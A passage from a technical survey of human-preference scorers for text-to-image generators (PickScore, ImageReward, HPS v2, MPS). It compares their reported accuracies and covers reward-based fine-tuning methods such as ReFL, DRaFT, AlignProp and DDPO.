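The gain may not be entirely due to taste. Successive Pick-a-Pic pairs often share a prompt and an image, so any held-out pairs from the same run of comparisons as a user's training pairs would have been easier to predict. Bai and colleagues also used the personal scores to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5. A language model given a profile of each user chose the steered images 63.0% of the time, while the images' average PickScore hardly changed.

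However, Chen and colleagues found 12,487 pairs in the Pick-a-Pic training set that different users had labelled, and the users agreed on 94% of them. They attribute this high agreement to strict rating instructions, but the app only asked people which image they preferred. The repeated pairs make up about 2% of the training set and are unlikely to be typical, because agreement on them is so far above the experts' 68.0%.

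### Comparing generators

Kirstain and colleagues also tested how well the scorers rank whole generators. They calculated Elo ratings for 45 combinations of generator and guidance scale from about 14,000 choices that users had made for the test prompts. They then recalculated the ratings using each scorer's predictions in place of the users' choices. PickScore's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the users', compared with 0.67 for the Human Preference Score, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP-H.

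PickScore had an advantage here because its training data came from users of the same app and images from the same generators. ImageReward did better in its own team's study. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators on real users' prompts, and the ranking by average ImageReward score matched the human ranking exactly. CLIP's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human one. However, the study covered only six generators, and the human judges were the paper's authors, who followed the same guidelines as the annotators.

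The choice of prompts also affects such rankings. When Xu and colleagues used MS-COCO captions instead of users' prompts, DALL·E 2 moved from third to first by ImageReward score. Kirstain and colleagues argue that these captions, which describe everyday photographs, are a poor sample of what people want from a generator. Their users asked for images such as a panda as a mad scientist or a giant ice cream cone melting into a river through a city.

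### Choosing the best of many images

Both teams tested best-of-n selection with human judges. Xu and colleagues used DiffusionDB prompts with 9, 25 or 64 existing images, let each scorer select its top three, and asked three annotators to rank those images. Kirstain and colleagues used Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to generate 100 images for each of 100 test prompts, combining five random starting points with 20 prompt templates for variety. One template was "breathtaking [prompt]. award-winning, professional, highly detailed". Judges then compared PickScore's top image with each alternative.

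| How often people preferred the model's choice to (%) | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| A random image from the set | 77.1 | 82.0 |
| CLIP's choice | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| The aesthetic predictor's choice | 69.8 | 85.1 |

The columns can't be used to compare ImageReward with PickScore, because the images, judges and procedures differ. In the PickScore column, PickScore's choice beat a random image made from the user's plain prompt 71.4% of the time, almost the same rate as against CLIP's choice from 100 images, so selecting with CLIP may have achieved very little. The aesthetic predictor's choices lost to PickScore's more often than random images did, perhaps because the predictor ignores the prompt and can select a beautiful image that doesn't match it.

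The templates seem to have made the typical image worse, since PickScore's choice won more often against random images from all the templates (82.0%) than against those from the plain prompt (71.4%). Part of PickScore's success must have come from avoiding templates that worked badly.

Xu and colleagues later compared the preference models by using each one to pick the best of 64 images. On real users' prompts, people preferred ImageReward's choices to the ordinary output of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 73.3% of comparisons, PickScore's in 72.2% and the Human Preference Score's in 67.2%. The ranking depends on the evaluation, however, because ImageReward and PickScore were each more accurate than the other on their own team's test set.

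The same experiment shows how selecting images by a score inflates that score. Images selected with ImageReward scored 1.23 points higher on ImageReward than the ordinary images, while those selected with PickScore scored only 0.60 points higher. Their win rates with human judges were only about one percentage point apart, so most of ImageReward's extra gain in score did not reflect a difference that people noticed. Xu and colleagues also used ImageReward to fine-tune the generator, using a method called ReFL.

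PickScore usually chose better-looking images than CLIP did (a higher aesthetic score for 68.5% of prompts) and images that matched the prompt better than the aesthetic predictor's choices (a higher CLIP score for 90.5%). But when Kirstain and colleagues examined validation pairs on which PickScore and CLIP-H disagreed, they noticed PickScore often scored the more attractive image higher, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt". They didn't measure how often this happened. It can't be worked out from the human win rates either, because the judges gave only an overall preference, and a beautiful image that leaves out part of the prompt can still win.

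## Human Preference Score v2 and what the accuracy figures measure

ImageReward and PickScore learned almost entirely from images made by Stable Diffusion and its variants. In June 2023, the team that made the first Human Preference Score released HPS v2 and a dataset, HPD v2, that covers a wider range of generators. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reported a preference accuracy of 83.3% on the HPD v2 test set, compared with 65.1% for ImageReward and 70.5% for PickScore on their own test sets. PickScore reaches 79.8% on the HPD v2 test set, so most of its gap with HPS v2 comes from the difference in test sets.

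### How the team built HPS v2

HPD v2 contains 798,090 choices between images for the same prompt, covering 433,760 images. The training images came from four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2 and CogView2) and photographs in MS-COCO. The test set added five more generators, all of which HPS v2 scores lower than Stable Diffusion. One annotator ranked each training group of four images, and ten annotators ranked each of the 400 test groups of nine or ten images.

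Most of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, where 28.5% included "artstation", the name of an art-sharing site, and about 15% named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. A generator trained without such words may ignore them, which would make a comparison unfair. Wu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence. This sometimes removed more than style words, such as the mention of oil painting in a request for a Renaissance oil painting of the goddess Isis, or Robert Redford's name in a request for a Star Wars portrait of him. The generators used the rewritten prompts, so the labels still fit the images, but HPS v2 learned from plainer prompts than people usually write.

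The team employed 57 contractors, 50 to rank images and seven to check the rankings. None had special training in art. Candidates first ranked 300 groups of images. The team hired 61% of the candidates, including some who disagreed with the checkers but could explain their choices.

Under the guidelines, annotators were to choose the more attractive, less distorted image even if the other one matched the prompt better, and to rely on the prompt mainly when two images were about equally appealing. For "a cat with two horns on its head", they were supposed to prefer a well-drawn cat with elf ears to a badly distorted image. This may be one reason the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, gets 76.8% on the HPD v2 test set while plain CLIP gets 65.1%.

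Like PickScore, HPS v2 is a fine-tuned CLIP ViT-H/14 (CLIP-H). It was trained for 4,000 steps with 128 pairs per step. Wu and colleagues updated only the last 20 of the image encoder's 32 layers and the last 11 of the text encoder's 24. Freezing all the image layers reduced accuracy from 83.3% to 78.4%, while freezing all the text layers reduced it only to 82.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the image encoder.

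Human Preference Score v2 used an automated search to set the learning rate, the number of trainable layers and other settings for the highest accuracy on the HPD v2 test set. This makes its 83.3% accuracy somewhat optimistic, because the search could pick settings that happened to suit those images. The effect is probably small, because learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ all gave between 82.9% and 83.3%. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the 3.5-point lead over PickScore.

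### Version 2.1

Little is known about how the team trained version 2.1, which became a common reward for fine-tuning generators. *HPS v2* (2023), the documentation for the scorer's software package, says only that the team used "higher quality datasets". The announcement is dated 09/02/2024, which probably means 9 February, because it includes a new year greeting and Lunar New Year fell the next day. The weight files that the user xswu uploaded to Hugging Face for versions 2 and 2.1 are almost exactly the same size, which suggests that the architecture did not change.

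Version 2.1 is slightly more accurate than version 2, with 84.1% on the HPD v2 test set and 66.8% on ImageReward's. Version 2 remained in use as a reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) fine-tuned generators with it and with PickScore, and warned that PickScore may encourage sexual images even when the prompt does not ask for them. Wu and colleagues had filtered explicit prompts out of HPD v2.

### MPS and separate criteria

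*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separated some of the qualities that a single preference combines. Annotators compared 918,315 pairs of images on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. The resulting scorer, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), adds a cross-attention layer to CLIP-H. Each criterion has a list of related words, such as "light" and "color" for aesthetics, and the layer ignores parts of the prompt unrelated to those words. MPS can therefore give the same image a different score for each criterion.

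MPS predicted overall preferences correctly 74.2% of the time on its own test set, compared with 69.5% for PickScore. A model with PickScore's design reached 70.7% after training on the new data, and adding cross-attention raised this to 74.1%, so the architecture mattered more than the data. Two older scores came within about a point of MPS on the criteria that suited them. Plain CLIP reached 82.7% on prompt match, and the aesthetic predictor reached 82.9% on aesthetics. PickScore reached about 71% on each, as might be expected from a scorer that blends the two.

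### Comparing scorers with people

On ImageReward's test set, HPS v2 chose the image people preferred 65.7% of the time. Two annotators judging the same kind of images agreed 65.3% of the time. A scorer can exceed that agreement rate without having better judgement than anyone, if it consistently picks the majority's favourite. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first image in every pair. Two random people would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a scorer that always chose the first image would match a random person 70% of the time.

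The limit depends on how disagreement is distributed across the image pairs. If two people agree 65.3% of the time, the best possible accuracy against one person's choices is between 65.3% and 77.7%. The lower figure applies if people split evenly on some pairs and all agree on the rest, and the higher figure applies if every pair divides people to the same degree. HPS v2 could therefore be close to the limit on this test or about 12 points below it. The agreement rate is also uncertain, because Xu and colleagues estimated it from only 40 prompts, with a spread of 5.6 points.

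The HPD v2 test set uses the average ranking of ten people, so a scorer could in principle reach 100% by predicting that average. Two annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, while a single annotator agreed with the average ranking 85.0% of the time. HPS v2's 83.3% is also agreement with the average ranking, so it is slightly less accurate than a typical annotator.

For ImageReward's data, the corresponding agreement between one annotator and the majority is only 53.9%. This is odd, since people should usually agree with a majority more easily than with one other person, so it is safer not to use the figure as a benchmark. Papers also use the term "agreement" differently. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports an average "convergence" of 59.9% for HPD v2's annotators, which is probably a different measure from the 78.1% above.

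### How the test set affects accuracy

Ma and colleagues, whose own scorer uses a vision-language model, also compared the older scorers on four test sets. The newest set, HPDv3, includes high-quality photographs and images from more recent generators such as FLUX.1 Dev.

| Preference accuracy (%) | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPDv3 | HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 60.8 | 57.1 | 48.6 | 65.1 |
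| Aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 76.8 |
| First Human Preference Score | 66.7 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 77.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 65.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 58.6 | 74.0 |
| HPS v2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| MPS | 63.1 | 67.5 | 64.3 | 83.5 |

Scorers tend to do best on data collected in the same way as their training data. PickScore and the first Human Preference Score learned from choices that users made about their own images, and they lead on Pick-a-Pic. ImageReward, HPS v2 and MPS learned from paid annotators, and they lead on ImageReward's test set. HPS v2 even does worse than its predecessor on Pick-a-Pic. This comparison may not be exact, because the older scorers' Pick-a-Pic figures match those of Kirstain and colleagues, who gave partial credit for ties, and Ma and colleagues may have scored the newer models differently.

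Small differences between papers deserve little weight. Zhang and colleagues report 71.2% for plain CLIP on the HPD v2 test set, six points above the figure in the table. On their own test set, their results for the first Human Preference Score and HPS v2 differ by no more than 0.01 points on any of the four criteria. Two separately trained models would rarely match so closely, so one of them may have been tested twice by mistake.

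HPD v2 is also an easy test because every pair compares images from two different generators, often of very different quality. On pairs from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time and HPS v2 was right 98.8% of the time. On pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, the figures were 65.2% and 72.0%.

HPS v2 did worst on images from VQGAN+CLIP, a generator absent from its training data. When these images were compared with images from two other generators, HPS v2 picked the preferred image only 51.5% of the time, though annotators agreed with each other more than 60% of the time. VQGAN+CLIP makes an image by adjusting it repeatedly to raise its CLIP score. HPS v2 probably did poorly because it is fine-tuned from CLIP, so some of the quirks that wrongly raise an image's CLIP score also raise its HPS v2 score.

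The team later built a harder test set with images from ten better generators. HPS v2's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 73.2%, agreement between people fell from 78.1% to 65.4%, and the aesthetic predictor's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 57.8%. HPS v2's weights were the same in both tests, so its ten-point drop came entirely from the change of test set. Version 2.1 reached 74.8% on the harder set. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports still lower figures on a recent benchmark, MM-RewardBench2: 54.0% for ImageReward, 54.7% for HPS v2 and 58.6% for PickScore.

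Fine-tuning and best-of-n selection require a scorer to compare images from the same generator, which the HPD v2 test doesn't measure. *HPSv3++* (2026) argues that training on pairs with large differences in quality may also encourage overoptimization. Its dataset contains only pairs from one recent generator, Qwen-Image. On those pairs, ImageReward predicted which image people preferred aesthetically 58.5% of the time and which they thought matched the prompt better 63.6% of the time.

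### Small gaps between average scores

Wu and colleagues also used HPS v2 to rank generators, averaging each one's scores over 800 prompts in each of four styles. On the animation prompts, the averages for 20 generators ranged from 23.34 to 28.24. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 27.26 and version 2.0 scored 27.48, a gap of 0.22 points, or 0.0022 in cosine similarity. The gap is probably real, since averages over groups of 80 prompts varied by only about 0.16 points, which implies an error of roughly 0.05 points in the average over all 800.

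If two images for the same prompt differed by 0.22 points, the Bradley–Terry model at a temperature of 100 would predict that people choose the higher-scoring one 55% of the time. This calculation doesn't work for a gap between averages, because very different win rates can produce the same gap. Stable Diffusion 2.0 could score 0.1 points lower on 80 of every 100 prompts and 1.5 points higher on the other 20. Its average would still be 0.22 points higher, but its win rate would be only 20%. If it scored 0.22 points higher on every prompt, its win rate would be 100%. The variation between groups suggests that single images' scores vary by about 1.4 points, six times the gap, so it is hard to estimate the win rate from the averages alone.

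Version 2.1 spreads the scores out more. The gap between the same two generators on the animation prompts grows to 1.06 points, although people's preferences between them did not change. Between two images, that gap would mean a predicted preference of 74% instead of 55%. Some generators also changed order. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 averaged 0.06 points more than SDXL Refiner 0.9 under version 2, but 1.61 points less under version 2.1. The package documentation warns against comparing scores between the two versions. In fine-tuning, the wider scale also weakens the effect of a given KL penalty.

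A win rate also depends on how votes are counted, because a majority vote can make a modest preference look strong. HPS v2 scored images from the generator adapted with the first Human Preference Score an average of 0.50 points higher than those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. A gap of that size between two images would correspond to a 62% chance that one person prefers the higher-scoring image. If five people voted independently with those odds, the adapted generator's image would get a majority about 72% of the time, which matches the share of prompts that generator won in the earlier human evaluation. The match is partly luck, because the prompts were different and the gap must have varied between them.

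HPS v2 can still rank generators fairly well. Across 11 generators, Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between its scores and human judgement, compared with 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward. But HPS v2 gave identical scores to Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1 Dev, three of the newer generators.

### Average and individual taste

HPS v2's single score represents the average taste of a small group of 57 contractors, 50 of whom were between 18 and 35.

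The alternative is to use a separate reward for each person, as Bai and colleagues did in their October 2026 study of 631 Pick-a-Pic users. They first tested the idea on five simulated users whose choices followed known weights on five scores: plain CLIP, the aesthetic predictor, a measure of colourfulness, HPS v2 and PickScore. Weights fitted to 100 of a simulated user's pairs predicted 89% to 91% of that user's choices, compared with 77% to 82% for the best single score.

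Modeling the real users required more detailed descriptions of the images. A vision-language model checked 50,000 images for 512 attributes, and a neural network compressed the results into 50 numbers per image. A second network learned to score new images on those 50 dimensions while also learning from people's choices. Each user's weights on the 50 scores combine shared weights with a personal adjustment, which a penalty keeps small unless the user's choices support a larger one.

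Personal weights raised accuracy from 69.5% to about 77%. Retraining the scoring network alongside the users' weights contributed about 2.5 points, and the shared part of the weights about 0.4. Using more than 50 dimensions did not help. The 631 users had the most recorded choices, and 390 of them had more than 60 pairs for training, so the overall figure mostly reflects people who had made many comparisons.

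Bai and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 towards a user's taste by adjusting its starting noise over 30 steps to increase the personal reward. The language model GPT-5.5, instructed to ignore general image quality, chose the steered images 63.0% of the time. Adding a description of the user's taste to the prompt instead gave a win rate of 55.7%. HPS v2 scored the steered image higher in 52.0% of comparisons, and PickScore did so in 47.6%.

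## Fine-tuning with the reward's gradient, 2023

ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 are neural networks, so ordinary machine-learning software can calculate the score's gradient, which describes how a small change to any pixel would change the score. In 2023 three teams used this gradient to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. Xu and colleagues introduced Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL) alongside ImageReward in April. Google DeepMind introduced DRaFT in September, and Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind introduced AlignProp in October. The methods differ mainly in how many denoising steps the gradient passes through.

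### What the gradient adds and what it costs

A training method that uses only the score must compare many generated images to find what the good ones have in common. The gradient is far more informative because it gives a direction of improvement for each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 image. The generator's denoising network and decoder are also differentiable, so backpropagation can continue from the pixels into the generator's weights and show how to change each one to raise the score.

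The difficulty is that the generator runs its network 40 or 50 times to make one image, and each run starts from the output of the one before. A change in a weight affects every step, so the full gradient is a sum with one term per step. If the steps are numbered backwards from the finished image, the term for step i is

score gradient × J_1 × J_2 × … × J_(i−1) × effect of the weights on step i

Each J is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the noisy image entering a step alters the image leaving it. With 50 steps, the number of Js in a term falls from 49 for the first step to zero for the last.

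Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every layer at every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. In the AlignProp paper, *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that training Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes about 20 GB for a single denoising step and would take about 1 TB for 50. Training a LoRA instead of the full weights halved that. Gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed, reduced it to 15 GB but roughly doubled the computation per training step. DRaFT uses the same two techniques.

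The long products of matrices can also make the gradient explode. If every step enlarged the gradient by 20%, five steps would enlarge it about 2.5 times and 50 steps about 9,000 times. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes memory and exploding gradients as the two well-known obstacles to this kind of training, and both still apply to current generators.

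### ReFL

ReFL avoids both obstacles by passing the gradient through one step only. To choose the step, Xu and colleagues examined how early ImageReward could distinguish good samples from bad ones. A diffusion model can jump from any noisy image straight to a prediction of the clean one:

predicted clean image = (noisy image − σ × predicted noise) / α

Here α and σ are the amounts of image and noise in the mixture at that step. Early on, many pictures are compatible with the noisy image, and the prediction is roughly their average, so it looks blurry. It sharpens as the noise disappears.

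Xu and colleagues generated images of a mountain landscape from different starting noises in 40 steps and scored the predicted clean image along the way. Up to step 15, every sample scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, some good samples began to stand out, but the scores did not yet reliably predict final quality. After step 30, the scores generally separated good samples from bad. The published plot covers a single prompt, so step 30 is only a rough threshold.

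A round of ReFL training goes as follows:

1. Update the generator with its original training loss, using captioned images from LAION's most highly rated subset.
2. Take a user's prompt and some random noise, and choose a random stopping point between steps 30 and 40.
3. Run the generator up to that point without recording gradients.
4. Run one more step with gradients switched on, jump to the predicted clean image and decode it into pixels.
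5. Score the image with ImageReward and adjust the generator's weights to raise the score.

The original training loss keeps the generator close to what it learned from real images, which slows overfitting to the scorer. Xu and colleagues also multiplied the reward loss by 0.001. Their reward loss has a hinge form, which *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adopted as max(0, threshold − score). Once an image scores above the threshold, it no longer affects the weights.

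For the human evaluation, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ReFL and with three methods that do not use the reward model's gradient. Every method used ImageReward as the reward model and trained for one pass over 20,000 samples. Judges then ranked the images generated for 466 prompts from real users.

| Fine-tuning method | Preferred to original Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) |
|---|---|
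| ReFL | 58.8 |
| Labelling bad images "Weird image." | 55.2 |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9 |
| Weighting images by reward | 39.5 |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0 |

Wu and colleagues had used the "Weird image." method with the first Human Preference Score, and Lee and colleagues had weighted images by reward. RAFT repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own highest-scoring images. ReFL did almost as well on 90 deliberately difficult prompts (58.5%).

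In direct comparisons, judges preferred ReFL's images to those from the "Weird image." method, the next best, only 52% of the time. ReFL also improved on the original generator by less than ImageReward did when used to choose the best of 64 images. That approach won 73.3% of comparisons in a separate test, but ReFL needs only one image per prompt after training.

### DRaFT and its shorter versions

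*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which runs all 50 denoising steps and scores the finished image. In its first form, the method passes the gradient back through every step into a LoRA. The reward model therefore rates finished images, like those in its training data, while ReFL gives it predictions made before denoising is complete.

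DRaFT-K also generates the image in full, but passes the gradient through only the last K steps and treats the earlier steps as fixed. If K is 1, memory use is low enough that checkpointing is unnecessary.

DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") refines DRaFT-1. The gradient from a single last step depends partly on the random noise in that particular image, and DRaFT-LV averages out some of this randomness. It adds a small amount of fresh noise to the finished image, has the generator remove it, and scores the result, repeating this several times and adding up the gradients. The extra samples need little extra computing because they reuse an image that has already been through 50 steps. With two extra samples, DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for about 10% more computing.

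DRaFT-1 is the same as ReFL with the stopping point fixed at the last step. Xu and colleagues had tried using only the last step and reported very unstable training and bad results, so they chose the step at random. Clark and colleagues did not have this problem, and DRaFT-1 slightly outperformed ReFL in their tests.

Neither paper explains the difference. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, is unlikely to be the reason, because DRaFT-1 performed almost identically with limits from 0.001 to 1,000. Numerical precision is a possible cause, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the generator in half precision, while Clark and colleagues kept their LoRA weights in full precision. The two groups also used different scorers.

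### Why a shorter gradient worked better

Clark and colleagues trained each version on HPS v2 for 10,000 steps and measured the average HPS v2 score on its benchmark prompts:

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average HPS v2 score |
|---|---|
| Original | 26.95 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 30.33 |
| DRaFT-30 | 31.16 |
| DRaFT-10 | 34.31 |
| DRaFT-5 | 35.00 |
| DRaFT-1 | 34.67 |
| DRaFT-LV | 35.36 |
| ReFL | 34.27 |

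This is surprising because only the 50-step version uses the true derivative of the score, while the others ignore how the weights affect earlier steps. But Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew sharply with K. For K above 30, it was also almost at right angles to the DRaFT-1 gradient, which suggests that the terms from early steps were much larger than the one from the last step.

Clipping the gradients very strictly improved 50-step training substantially, which is further evidence that exploding gradients had harmed it, but it still performed worse than DRaFT-1. The training settings may explain part of the remaining gap, since they were the same for every version and may have suited small values of K.

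Training on the last step can change the whole image because the generator uses the same weights at every step. Clark and colleagues tested this by applying a DRaFT-1 LoRA during only part of denoising. It had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially, and using it in the early steps helped too.

However, ReFL and DRaFT-LV have a limited effect on the early steps, which largely determine where things go in the picture. In examples that Liang and colleagues made with the newer generator FLUX.1 Dev, both methods left the layout much as it was. If the original generator puts a dog on the wrong side of a cat, these methods may improve the fur without moving the dog.

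### Speed, scores and style

In their first comparison, Clark and colleagues used the names of 45 common animals as prompts and the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient method from earlier that year, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4. DDPO's developers supplied new results for this comparison because the code behind their published ones had a bug. DRaFT-LV was about twice as fast as ReFL. With longer training, the methods began producing very similar images, an early example of diversity loss.

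DRaFT-LV averaged 35.36 on HPS v2, 8.4 points above the original generator. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the best of the generators that Clark and colleagues took from the HPS v2 benchmark, averaged 27.86. A gap of 8.4 between two images would imply that people choose the higher-scoring one more than 99.9% of the time. That is hard to believe, and the comparison did not include human judges.

When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore instead and kept HPS v2 as a held-out scorer, the average HPS v2 score rose by about 1.8 points to 28.70, roughly a fifth of the gain from training on HPS v2 itself. Much of the gain from training on HPS v2 was therefore probably specific to that scorer. Even the 1.8-point gain may be somewhat inflated, since both scorers are fine-tuned versions of CLIP-H and may share some of its biases. Changing the training prompts mattered less. DRaFT-LV still reached 33.49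 on the benchmark after training on HPS v2 with Pick-a-Pic prompts.

The scorers also pushed images towards quite different styles. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned separate generators on the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPS v2, using the same 45 animal prompts for each. HPS v2 generally made images more colourful and less photographic. The style carried over to subjects other than animals.

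They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT-LV for twice as long on prompts from HPD v2, using a weighted sum of all three scores as the reward. The resulting images were more detailed and stylised than the original generator's, and some followed the prompt better. The original drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly less than half the time, while the fine-tuned version almost always did. But it also added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

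Clark and colleagues could adjust the strength of the style after training because they used a LoRA. Multiplying the LoRA weights by a number below 1 gave images between those of the original and fine-tuned generators, and they used 0.75 for the combined model. Adding together LoRAs trained on PickScore and HPS v2 mixed their styles without further training.

### AlignProp

AlignProp passes the gradient further back, through a varying number of steps. When Prabhudesai and colleagues passed it through all 50, the generator collapsed within two training epochs and made the same image for every prompt. They therefore chose the number of steps, K, at random between 0 and 50, so that early steps received some training without every gradient passing through all 50. In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk with HPS v2 as the reward, people preferred AlignProp to the original Stable Diffusion for image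 quality in 79.2% of 500 responses and for match with the prompt in 65.6%. They also preferred it to ReFL, in 71.2% and 65.0% of responses respectively. On four A100 GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPS v2 score of 28 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

The AlignProp and DRaFT papers reach different conclusions about the best K. After 100 epochs of AlignProp training, the average HPS v2 score was 33.0 with a random K, 31.4 with K fixed at 10 and 29.1 with K fixed at 1. In the DRaFT experiments, K = 1 did slightly better than K = 10. The two teams used different training settings and stopped at different points, so K = 1 may have needed more training in the AlignProp experiment. The human study doesn't settle the question because it compared AlignProp with ReFL, not DRaFT.

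Another approach uses the gradient to adjust each image's starting noise without changing the model's weights. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) did this in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*. The process took about ten minutes per image until Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, cut it to between 20 and 50 seconds by using one-step generators.

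### What has happened to these methods since

Training through a single step remains common because it uses few computing resources. *CRAFT* (2026) used ReFL to teach a generator to reproduce particular subjects, and described single-step methods as well suited to large diffusion transformers because of the methods' memory use and stability. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) applied a modified ReFL to three image generators, including Z-Image-Turbo.

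Reward gradients have drawbacks that better engineering may not remove. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) points out that the reward must be differentiable, which rules out many simple checks, such as whether an image contains exactly three apples. It also argues that following the gradient carries a higher risk of overoptimization. The first problem can sometimes be avoided. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form to reward images that compress well, and they used an object detector's confidence scores to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market.

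Newer methods try to train the early steps without computing the full gradient. LeapAlign generates an image normally, picks two random points along the way, and replaces the later part of the process with two jumps, one between those points and one from the second point to the end. The scorer rates the real finished image, but the gradient passes through only the two jumps. Liang and colleagues also multiply the part of the gradient that passes through both jumps by 0.3, because that part is most likely to explode.

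Liang and colleagues tested layouts with GenEval, a benchmark that automatically checks the number, colour and position of objects. They trained FLUX.1 Dev on prompts similar to GenEval's, with HPS v2.1 as the reward. LeapAlign raised the model's GenEval score from 65.4% to 74.2%, while the best older reward-gradient method reached 71.0%.

That advantage did not appear when Wang and colleagues trained the same generator on general prompts from HPD v2:

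| FLUX.1 Dev | HPS v2.1 score | GenEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.16 | 63.3 |
| ReFL | 39.30 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | 39.00 | 68.3 |
| LeapAlign | 40.63 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 41.34 | 69.9 |

FlowBP-Lagrange, the team's own method, extends LeapAlign by using several points from the original path to make each jump more accurate. The 2023 methods still achieved about 80% of FlowBP-Lagrange's gain in HPS v2.1, the score used for training, and DRaFT-LV achieved about three-quarters of FlowBP-Lagrange's gain on GenEval. Training the early steps therefore seems to matter most when the training prompts specify a layout.

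## Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and preference pairs, 2023 to 2024

ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp require a differentiable reward. Policy-gradient fine-tuning uses only the score, not its gradient, so almost anything that returns a number can serve as the reward. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### How DDPO works

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement learning methods that train a system to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. They require the probability of the system's actions, but the probability of a finished image is impractical to calculate because many denoising paths could lead to it. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate action. They called the method denoising diffusion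 policy optimization (DDPO).

DDPO uses a sampler that adds a little fresh noise at each step. The network predicts a mean, and the sampler draws the next noisy image from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) around it. The probability of a single step therefore has an exact formula, where σ is the amount of fresh noise:

log p(next image) = −‖next image − mean‖² / (2σ²) + constant

A round of training goes as follows:

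1. Generate 256 images in 50 steps each and record every noisy image along the way.
2. Score the finished images. The earlier steps get no score of their own.
3. Subtract the running average score for the same prompt and divide by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is positive for images that are better than usual for their prompt.
4. Change the generator's weights to make all 50 steps more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

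To make a step more likely, training moves the predicted mean towards the noisy image that the sampler drew. If random noise pushed a picture towards a better result, the network learns to predict that direction. GRPO, which became common on newer generators, also compares each image with others for the same prompt.

Generating images takes most of the computation, so DDPO updates the generator four times on each round of images. After the first update, the images no longer come from the current generator. DDPO corrects for this by giving each denoising step an importance weight, which is the step's probability under the current generator divided by its probability under the generator that made the image. The correction becomes inaccurate if the two generators differ too much, so DDPO uses clipping, which stops a step from contributing once its weight has moved more than 0.0001 away from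 1 in the intended direction. Black and colleagues found they needed a much smaller clipping range than is standard in reinforcement learning.

This procedure multiplies the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the generator's weights by the score. It never differentiates the score itself, so the reward can be a file size or a comparison of two texts.

DDPO needs many more images than a reward-gradient method. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image of 16,384 values, so 50 steps involve about 800,000 random draws, and DDPO gets only one score for all of them. Most of the draws have little effect on the score, but DDPO gives them all the same credit. The errors this adds to the model's updates average out only over many images.

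### DDPO's rewards and results

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four rewards. Two were based on the image's JPEG file size, one rewarding small files and the other large ones. The third was the LAION aesthetic predictor. The fourth was the text similarity between the prompt and a description of the image generated by the vision-language model LLaVA.

On the first three rewards, DDPO clearly beat training that weights images by their reward, even when the weighted training repeatedly generated fresh images. The corrected aesthetic score of 7.4, reported by Clark and colleagues, took about 195 rounds of training. The generator reached this score by turning natural-looking animals into artistic drawings. Only about one in 3,800 of the web images that LAION scored reached 6.5.

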